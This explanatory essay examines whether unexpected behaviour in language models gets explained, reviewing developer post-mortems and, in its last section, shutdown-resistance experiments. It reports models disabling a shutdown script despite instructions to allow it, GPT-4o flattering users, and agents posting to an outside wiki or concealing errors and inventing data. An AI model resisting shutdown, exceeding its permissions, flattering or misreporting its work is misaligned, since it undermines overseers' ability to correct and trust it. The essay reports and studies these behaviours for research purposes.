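# Will unexpected behaviour in large neural networks be explained? The claim and the record so far

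## What the claim says and what would count as an explanation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automatic procedure. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that take in text and produce more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers test these models before release, but the models still do things that the developers neither intended nor predicted. This unexpected behaviour can be as minor as an odd verbal habit or as serious as an agent (a model that acts through software tools) breaking into a computer unrelated to its task.

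A common response to unexpected behaviour in a neural network is that the network is a machine built by engineers, who will find the cause with enough time. How far that is true depends partly on the record so far and partly on what a person will accept as "the cause", which is harder to pin down.

### How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

Training starts from random weights and a very large body of text. The network receives a passage with its continuation withheld and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a single number, the loss:

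$$L(w) = -\log p_w(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights together. The loss is large when the network gave the true continuation a low probability. Calculus supplies, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves every weight a little that way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

The factor $\eta$ sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent. After an enormous number of steps, the weights have whatever values happened to make the text predictable.

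The resulting network continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it by running much the same procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically conversations in which an assistant answers well. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores do not specify how the network should produce a good answer, so it can score highly in ways that nobody had in mind.

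Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that nobody writes these systems line by line, and every leading AI company now has a team whose job is to work out what its own AI is doing. Neel Nanda, who runs such a team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the last decade's progress did not come from anyone carefully designing a good network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, contrasts these systems with ordinary software. He writes that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at any precise level why it picks one word over another.

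Developers can inspect a neural network at any point, so "black box" is an odd name for it. They have every weight and can record every activation, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. Anyone with enough patience could check the arithmetic by hand. But developers lack a way to translate these numbers into reasons for the network's behaviour.

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, shows what such a translation would look like. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the full meaning of every number in the program and predicted with some confidence how changing that number would affect its play. The site doesn't document this claim, but the contrast with trained networks holds even if a few of Deep Blue's numbers were harder to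 explain. Interpretability, the research that tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights and activations, has nothing comparable. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active "features", which people then try to name. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

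Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* argues that engineers' inability to precisely control the connections inside a model does not mean they don't know how the systems work. This is fair, since developers know the architecture, the training objective and a good deal about the data. But that knowledge is at the wrong level for most of the questions people ask. Someone can know all about gradient descent and still not understand why a model did something strange. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to asking how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, and getting a lecture on quantum fields instead of an explanation of the gears.

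### One behaviour, explained at four levels

Suppose a law firm uses a language model to summarise contracts, and in March its staff notice that some summaries mention an arbitration clause which the contract does not contain. (The case is invented.)

An engineer edits a hundred of the affected contracts, changing one detail at a time. Replacing "tenant" with "occupier" removes the phantom clause from nearly all the summaries. This is an input-level explanation, which identifies the part of the prompt or context that makes the behaviour appear and is tested by changing that part. The firm can now work around the problem, but it still doesn't know why the word "tenant" matters.

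A second engineer searches the fine-tuning data and finds several thousand sample summaries of residential leases, nearly all based on one publisher's template, which always includes an arbitration clause. When she retrains the model without them, the phantom clause goes away. She has found a training-level explanation, which identifies the data, reward or training step that produced the behaviour. She still cannot say what the network computes when it processes a lease, or why some leases full of the word "tenant" get accurate summaries.

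An interpretability researcher records the model's activations and finds a pattern that appears when the model processes residential leases and raises the probability of the word "arbitration" several layers later. When he suppresses the pattern, the arbitration clause disappears from the output. He has found the mechanism, which is the computation inside the model that produces the behaviour. He could not have guessed from the mechanism alone which training documents gave rise to it.

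None of the three has explained why the clause began appearing in March. The firm had used the same model since the previous autumn without complaint. The cause was a line the vendor added that month to the system prompt, the standing instructions that go in ahead of the user's text. The line, recorded in the vendor's change log, asked for full coverage of dispute resolution. When it is removed, the clause no longer appears. This is a system-level cause, meaning one outside the trained weights. Other examples would be a routing error or a numerical fault in the serving software. The added line explains the date, but not why a request for fuller coverage led the model to invent a clause when it could have reported that there was none.

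All four findings are true, and each suggests a fix that works, so four people could each honestly claim to have found the cause.

Real cases are seldom explained this fully. In 2024 people noticed that many language models judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had gathered statistics on which texts most strongly activate each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had used another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model gave its wrong answer, some of the strongest activations were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and in a calendar or a Bible 9.11 does come after 9.9. Suppressing those activations produced the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes the demonstration on If Anyone Builds It, applauded it and remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python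 program. Transluce found part of the mechanism and supported it with an experiment. The experiment doesn't show which training data gave dates and verses such weight, or whether the larger models that made the same mistake made it in the same way.

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) found answers at several levels for a behaviour they had planted themselves. They fine-tuned small open models on harmful medical advice, and the models then recommended urgent care less often. In the smallest model, on a sample prompt about a headache, the word "mild" gained the most influence on the answer. The biggest internal change was in the third layer from the end, and copying the original model's activations into that layer restored some of the urgent-care recommendations. Most of the fine-tuning examples that pushed hardest towards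 one bad answer also told patients to wait. The paper treats the word-level result as a correlation and the copying experiment as causal evidence. The researchers knew from the start what had changed between the original and fine-tuned models, which a developer facing a real surprise often does not.

### The claim in three strengths

The most modest version of the claim is that every unexpected behaviour has a cause that can be found. Hardly anyone disputes that there is a cause, since the network is arithmetic running on a computer. Whether people can find it is less certain, because an explanation has to be short enough for a person to follow, and a printout of several billion multiplications is not. *When the black box problem becomes the default message*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes what is fundamentally unknowable from what people could settle with enough resources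 and attention. It reports a critic's charge that AI companies keep this distinction vague in public, which can make questions nobody has pursued seem unanswerable. If the charge is right, some behaviours remain unexplained because too little effort has gone into explaining them, which slightly strengthens the modest claim.

A more demanding version holds that engineers will explain most unexpected behaviours soon enough to matter. "Soon enough" might mean before the behaviour does harm, before the developer retires the model, or before a successor trained on similar data does the same thing. Anthropic's stated goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027 is similar, though detecting a problem falls well short of explaining it. Since this version is about how many behaviours are explained and when, the record can count for or against it. It could also be true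 of verbal tics but not of how agents act.

Another version of the claim is that the problem is already solved. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said in an open letter to President Biden that advocates of AI safety rules often allude to the "black box" nature of the models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The letter did not specify these advancements. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The firm later made the same claim to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*. Martin Casado, one of its general partners, also made it at a forum in the US Senate.

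*Lies and deception* (Garrison Lovely and a co-author, 2024) reports that Nanda called the statement "massively against the scientific consensus" and said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". When pressed, Casado acknowledged that the claim was untrue. Carmack said that he had not proofread the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't much care about the issue.

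Both accounts of the affair come from the firm's opponents. Lovely and his co-author were attacking its campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book that warns against building superhuman AI. The accounts agree on the concession, however, which came from the firm's own partner. The letter had tied its claim to the integrity of open-source models. These are open in the sense that anyone may download the weights and read every number, whereas Deep Blue's engineers also knew what their numbers meant.

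### What to ask of an explanation

Any proposed explanation invites four questions: how long it took, at which level it explains, how anyone tested it, and what it leaves over.

The time taken to explain a behaviour needs a stated starting point. If a model comes out in March, users first report an oddity in November and the developer publishes a tested explanation in December, the lag is nine months from release and one month from the report. The lag from the report measures how fast engineers work once they know about a problem, while the lag from release also includes the months when nobody was looking for the cause.

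The level of explanation matters most when the explanation comes from a developer's post-mortem, the published account of what went wrong and why. The developer can correctly identify a faulty system prompt as the cause without examining the weights.

An explanation should be tested with a counterfactual experiment, which changes one thing and measures whether the behaviour changes. It isn't enough for the explanation to be plausible. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions shown, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they were making. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that AI research faces the same hazard. Several popular methods, including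 sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

This is why controls are needed. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of their model on correct medical advice, with every other setting the same. Its rate of urgent-care recommendations did not change significantly, while the rate for the copy trained on bad advice fell by between 8.6 and 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). So the drop came from the bad advice rather than from fine-tuning itself. A successful repair is weaker evidence of a behaviour's cause. The law firm's vendor could instruct the model never to mention arbitration unless the contract does, and the invented clause might well disappear without anyone learning where it came from.

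Most explanations leave part of the behaviour unexplained, and the size of that part is worth stating in numbers where they exist. When Ciaperoni and colleagues copied the original activations back into the third layer from the end, the urgent-care rate rose by 11.8 points, with an interval from 2.2 to 20.4. They call the recovery partial, which means that layer accounts for some of the effect, perhaps most of it, and the rest is unexplained.

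Even good answers to these questions in each case would not tell us what share of unexpected behaviours people manage to explain. Researchers write papers about the behaviours they have explained, and companies publish some post-mortems, but calculating the share would also require a count of all unexpected behaviours, and no public register of them seems to exist. Axios notes that companies largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour. *When the black box problem becomes the default message* points to unpublished research, internal monitoring logs and the findings of red teams, the testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. Some unexplained cases are published as descriptions. Ciaperoni and colleagues complain that much of the literature on changes in model behaviour documents what happened and under which conditions, but contains little on why.

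The missing cases probably make the claim look better than it is, though some of them would support it. An engineer who fixes a serving fault in an afternoon rarely writes a paper about it, so the published record lacks many of the easiest cases as well as the hopeless ones. The distortion is clearer for lags, because they are recorded only for behaviours that have been explained. A behaviour that users reported in 2023 and researchers explained in 2025 is recorded as a lag of two years, but one reported in the same month and still unexplained is left out, even though the wait for its explanation is already longer.

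## Developers' post-mortems of deployed models

Companies that run large models publish a post-mortem now and then, usually after enough users have complained. These accounts are a good place to start checking the claim because their writers can examine training data, reward scores, server logs and prompt histories that outsiders can't see. One of the most detailed public accounts of a habit that came out of training covers a model's references to goblins.

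### How OpenAI traced the goblins

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers asked colleagues to check for those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the release, and use of "gremlin" rose 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, and the company did not find them especially alarming.

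The habit got worse with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that some users complained of seeing the word "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI looked again, and this time it found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. The system prompt for Nerdy told the model to be a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

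Those two percentages are enough to compare the rates. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

so mentions per response were about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a fad picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. But the ratio can't show how much of the gap came from training. The prompt asks for playful language, and OpenAI thought that this explained part of the quirkiness. People who choose a nerdy mentor may also spend more time asking about Dungeons & Dragons, where goblins are on topic.

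OpenAI suspected that training was behind the models' use of "goblin" because the word had grown more common over successive releases. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing answers within a task rules out the possibility that goblins merely came up in tasks where every answer scored well.

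This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions came from responses without it, and OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present. So the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

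It also described a loop that could strengthen such a habit. If a reward favours playful answers and some of them mention goblins, the model starts to mention goblins more often. Developers then fine-tune a model on some of those answers, which makes it mention goblins even more. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

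OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and although it never shipped with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex's prompt telling the model not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, and Gizmodo reported that it became public on GitHub before OpenAI had explained why it was needed.

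OpenAI published its account on 29 April 2026, between five and six months after it first saw the pattern clearly. Gizmodo reported that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year. If they were right, the delay between the first sighting and the account was more than twice as long, and the earliest part of the behaviour has no published explanation, because OpenAI's figures start with GPT-5.1.

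### Which steps of the goblin account are measurements

OpenAI counted the words, computed Nerdy's share of them, measured which outputs the reward scored higher, followed the two rates through training and found goblins in the fine-tuning data. It inferred the feedback loop and the transfer between prompts from these measurements. The company distinguishes its inferences from its measurements fairly well, writing that the evidence "suggests" transfer and that later training "can" spread a tic.

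The main evidence for transfer is that the two rates rose together. This would happen if a habit rewarded under one prompt spread to everything else, but also if some other part of the training had raised the frequency of creature words everywhere by the same factor. The audit makes the second explanation less likely, since only one reward stood out. Settling the question would require training the model again without the Nerdy reward and with everything else unchanged. Ciaperoni and colleagues ran that kind of control when they fine-tuned a second copy of their model on correct medical advice. OpenAI reported no such run. The expense of retraining a flagship model for this would be hard to justify, though a small model might have been enough.

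Goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 after the company retired Nerdy, but this does not show that the training reward had caused them. Nerdy responses contained two thirds of the mentions, so if users who had chosen Nerdy went back to ordinary responses, about two thirds of the mentions would have disappeared whatever the reward had done.

GPT-5.5 is better evidence. It had no Nerdy personality in production and used the words more, so the prompt can't be the only cause and the habit must have come from training. It is still unclear whether it came from the reward or from the recycled examples. A later model wouldn't settle this, because OpenAI changed both at once. Filtering the words out of the fine-tuning data also makes the result harder to interpret. A model trained on the filtered data will probably mention goblins less, even if some reward still favours whimsy and produces it in a form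 nobody has thought to count.

OpenAI did not explain why a score meant to encourage nerdiness rewarded goblins more than other nerdy subjects. It reported that the preference appeared in 76.2% of datasets, but not how large the preference was. It has a good training-level explanation for the goblins that appeared under the Nerdy prompt and a plausible one for those that appeared without it. But the case is a partial failure for the version of the claim that requires an explanation "soon enough", because the successor model had picked up the habit before anyone understood it.

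### GPT-4o's flattery

A year earlier OpenAI had explained a more serious problem in a week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, which it had offered in ChatGPT since the previous May, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

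OpenAI's first explanation, on 29 April, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on its forum). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The GPT-4o update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour an agreeable answer over a better one. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

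Restoring the old version was a counterfactual test of the whole update, and it showed that something in the update caused the flattery. To find out which part, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change and measure their sycophancy, but it published no such results. It called its account an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of this happening broadly.

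OpenAI had stronger evidence for why it had missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. These admissions are more credible than most statements in a post-mortem, since a company gains little by inventing a warning it ignored.

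### Faults outside the weights

Most of the other well-known post-mortems trace the problem to a cause outside the network, and these problems have been explained much better. On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT began answering people in nonsense. According to the log in OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company was investigating at 11:40 p.m. and marked the issue as identified seven minutes later. It published the write-up about 25 hours after the first log entry. A model outputs numbers that stand for tokens, and after an optimisation the software was picking slightly wrong numbers. The fault was in the inference kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics chips, and appeared only in certain chip configurations. OpenAI rolled out a fix and the nonsense stopped. The write-up is a few sentences long and includes no data, but the explanation is specific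 and fits what people saw.

Anthropic took six weeks to explain a more complicated case. In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating in late August, found three separate faults, and described them on 17 September in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

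One fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of those requests. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle. On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change that had caused this fault.

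The history of the remaining fault began in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that their software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable next token when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. They installed a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens as the most probable. The engineers had a short program that reproduced the mismatch and were confident that they had found the root cause, so they rewrote the code and removed the workaround.

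The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, and that method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic eventually isolated it in another short program, which gave correct results on ordinary processors. The engineers had correctly explained the first bug and had a working demonstration of it, but acting on that explanation exposed users to a second bug that it did not cover.

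The final account is detailed down to the number formats, and few explanations of language model behaviour are as complete. Even so, Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has traced several outbursts by its chatbot Grok to instructions in the prompt. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. Someone had got around the review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI explained all this within about a day and began publishing Grok's prompts, but it did not name the person. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had offered a similar explanation for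 an incident in February. The company also left unclear whether the May change had anything to do with a reply in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll.

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. An update on the night of 7 July had restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing pieces of the prompt to see what changed, and singled out three lines of instructions: not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo any extremism already in a thread.

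This is the right kind of experiment, although xAI published no figures from it. It doesn't explain why instructions to be blunt and engaging led the model to praise Hitler, when many people given such instructions don't. On 12 July, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduced, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the underlying model before such instructions. His remark is compatible with the ablations, because the three lines may have triggered behaviour that the training data made possible. xAI published a test only of the three lines, not of the training data.

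A few days later, people who asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname could get "MechaHitler" as the answer. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral meme about its predecessor. xAI changed the prompt again.

The main post-mortem from 2026 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Users had complained since early March that it was getting worse. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March the company had deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning, and users disliked the result. On 26 March it shipped a feature that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of the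 reasons for its actions. On 16 April the company added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words or fewer.

Anthropic tested that line by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of evaluations. Performance dropped 3% on one evaluation. Its earlier tests had run for weeks and found nothing. The memory bug had passed human and automated code review, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm it.

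Outsiders could check part of this account. Stella Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted towards editing straight away instead of researching the problem first. InfoQ (2026) judged that the symptoms she reported closely matched the causes Anthropic named, though the post-mortem did not confirm all her claims.

### Complaints that nobody fully explained

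In the autumn of 2025, users of Codex said that it had got worse around the release of a new model on 15 September. OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full time. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, described a week in which engineers repeatedly proposed causes and tried to confirm or reject each one. They removed more than 60 software switches that might have obscured the cause, reviewed more than 100 code changes and reran evaluations on every recent version of the tool.

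They found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Accuracy fell when the tool repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more. A bug in the software that constrains the model's output caused answers to switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. But they found no "conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline, and Tibo suggested that the cause was a combination of small faults and changes in how people used the tool.

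The search missed at least one fault. In January 2026 a user reported that a security measure in Codex's command-line program, shipped on 1 October, was causing trouble, and gave a cause, a way to reproduce it and benchmarks. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), the user's account, links to the report and to the fix that followed. The fault had gone unreported for 99 days after release, including the week of the investigation. It can't explain complaints from September, which predate it.

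Late in 2023 users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy" and gave incomplete answers, especially to requests for code. On 8 December OpenAI (2023) replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change "certainly isn't intentional" and that model behaviour can be unpredictable. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reported that the company later said a problem might affect only a subset of prompts. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, OpenAI also wrote that training chat models is "not a clean industrial process" and that two runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities. That may be true, and it is a reason to expect surprises in general, but it doesn't identify the cause of this one.

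In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that after an update GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy", according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI seems never to have published a cause. It may have found one and kept it private, or trained the model out of the behaviour without understanding it. There may also have been less to explain than users thought. "Lazy" has no agreed measure, so it is hard even to establish when the behaviour began.

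### The cases side by side

| Case | First seen | Explained | Lag from first seen | Level | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 "laziness" | Late 2023 | No published cause found | Open | None | None |
| ChatGPT gibberish | 20 February 2024 | 22 February 2024 | About 25 hours | System | Fix ended the fault |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 25–27 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 | About a week | Training, tentative | Return to the old version; parts not tested separately |
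| Grok, South Africa | 14 May 2025 | 15 May 2025 | About a day | System | Prompt change reversed |
| Grok, "MechaHitler" | 8 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 3 days | System | Removal of prompt lines, no figures |
| Claude serving faults | Early August 2025 | 17 September 2025 | About 6 weeks | System | Changes reversed; short program reproduced the compiler bug |
| Codex decline | Mid-September 2025 | 31 October 2025, in part | About 6 weeks | Mostly system | Many causes tested, no main one found |
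| Goblins | November 2025 | 29 April 2026 | 5 to 6 months | Training | Comparison of scored answers; no retraining reported |
| Claude Code decline | Early March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | About 7 weeks | System | Removal of prompt lines; bug fixed |

Engineers explained the system-level faults in a day to seven weeks, usually with a test that a programmer would accept. The two training-level explanations are weaker. The one for sycophancy came quickly but stayed tentative, and the other, which is better, took months. Nine cases that companies or journalists chose to write about can't support an average. But the difference makes sense, because an engineer can reverse a prompt change in minutes and see what happens, whereas reversing a training decision means training again.

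### How far to trust a company's account of itself

Only OpenAI could have found the reward that favoured goblins, because only it had the scored answers. Such exclusive access is the best reason to take developers' post-mortems seriously, but it also means that outsiders can seldom check them. When Anthropic wrote that infrastructure bugs alone had caused its users' problems, and that it never lowers quality because of demand, readers had to take its word for both. A fault in the serving software is also a convenient finding for a company, which can fix it without harming the model's reputation.

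Companies also choose which incidents to write about. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that outside researchers had already found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. Constantin's *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (2026) reported that later that month the company described six more incidents, in which its models had concealed errors or invented data, and published a procedure for reporting future ones. This should make the public record more complete, although the company still decides what counts as an incident.

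None of these post-mortems describes a mechanism inside the model. That hardly matters for a routing error, because the weights worked normally, but it limits what OpenAI can do about the goblins. OpenAI can remove the reward that favoured creature words from the next training run, but it doesn't know what else the model learned from that reward. Codex started its comparison from two words that people had already noticed, and the raccoons and pigeons were found only when someone searched the data.

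## Investigations of why an agent acted as it did

When an agent sabotages a shutdown or breaks into a company's servers, people want to know what it was trying to achieve, partly because its goal helps predict what it will do next. If a model disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems, it should leave the script alone once the problems are done, but if it does so to stay running, it should keep resisting.

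An agent's motive can mean the goal its behaviour depends on, so that changing the goal changes the behaviour. The word need not imply that the model feels anything. Investigators look for the goal in the agent's actions and in its chain of thought, the reasoning that most recent models write out before they act. They can also run the agent again with different instructions.

### Why models disabled a shutdown script

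In July 2025 the AI safety organisation Palisade Research published a much-discussed experiment, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). The researchers gave each model some simple maths problems and told it partway through that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. The researchers then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed it every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes disabled the shutdown script.

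Critics pointed out that this instruction conflicted with the order to finish the problems. Palisade responded with four clearer prompts, the plainest of which added that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Sabotage became less common, but OpenAI's models still often disabled the script. One of them, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

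Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test, mainly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published its findings within about seven weeks as *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The model had to keep running a command to receive its next task, then submit all its answers at the end. On the third use, the command returned a warning that the next use would shut the machine down, so obeying meant losing the answers. DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model used the command again immediately. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so a model that looked around the file system and then used the command would fail DeepMind's test but pass Palisade's.

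| Instructions and setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 runs each | o3 and o4-mini, 500 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% complied | Not reported |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% | Not reported |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% | No resistance |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% | No resistance |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% | 100% |

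DeepMind got the idea for the clearer instructions from Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever the model failed to comply after an advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. When the instructions gave shutdown priority, the model stopped resisting.

The last row of the table is better evidence against a survival drive, because DeepMind went back to the unclarified instructions and removed the conflict itself. A model that valued staying on would still have had a reason to resist, but none did in 1,000 independent runs. The true failure rate is therefore probably below 0.3%, since $(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05$. That bound applies only to this test and these prompts.

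DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, where they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. The two teams' results are therefore compatible, and prompts that seem about equally clear to a person can produce quite different behaviour. DeepMind concluded that the environment was too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for survival, which might still exist.

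Palisade did not think this settled the matter. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade's researchers said explanations such as ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", and that they found stricter prompting had raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. If unclear instructions were the main cause, resistance should have fallen. DeepMind had not tested Grok 4. Palisade Research's later fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, says that current training appears to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which is close to DeepMind's view that the models were trying to finish their work.

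A commenter on Palisade's post tested a similar idea, that these models act as if a hidden grader were about to score them. The commenter rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule under which, after a shutdown notice, a model could earn points only by letting the shutdown happen. With this rule, o3 avoided shutdown in 0 of 100 runs and codex-mini in 1 of 100. Palisade had found that warning the models they would "never run again" substantially increased resistance, but under the scoring rule a similar warning produced at most two cases of resistance in 100. The commenter had tuned the prompt on two of the models, though not on o3.

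A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that "ambiguity" was a poor name for the cause, because the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from doing its task, and the same reasoning applies to almost any task. The commenter added that an explicit instruction overrode this reasoning here, but developers can't write one for every harmful shortcut a model might find. Someone who replied agreed that the model had reasoned this way, but thought it mattered whether a goal comes from the prompt, where people can change it, or stays with the model across contexts. The DeepMind experiments give good evidence only of a goal that came from the prompt.

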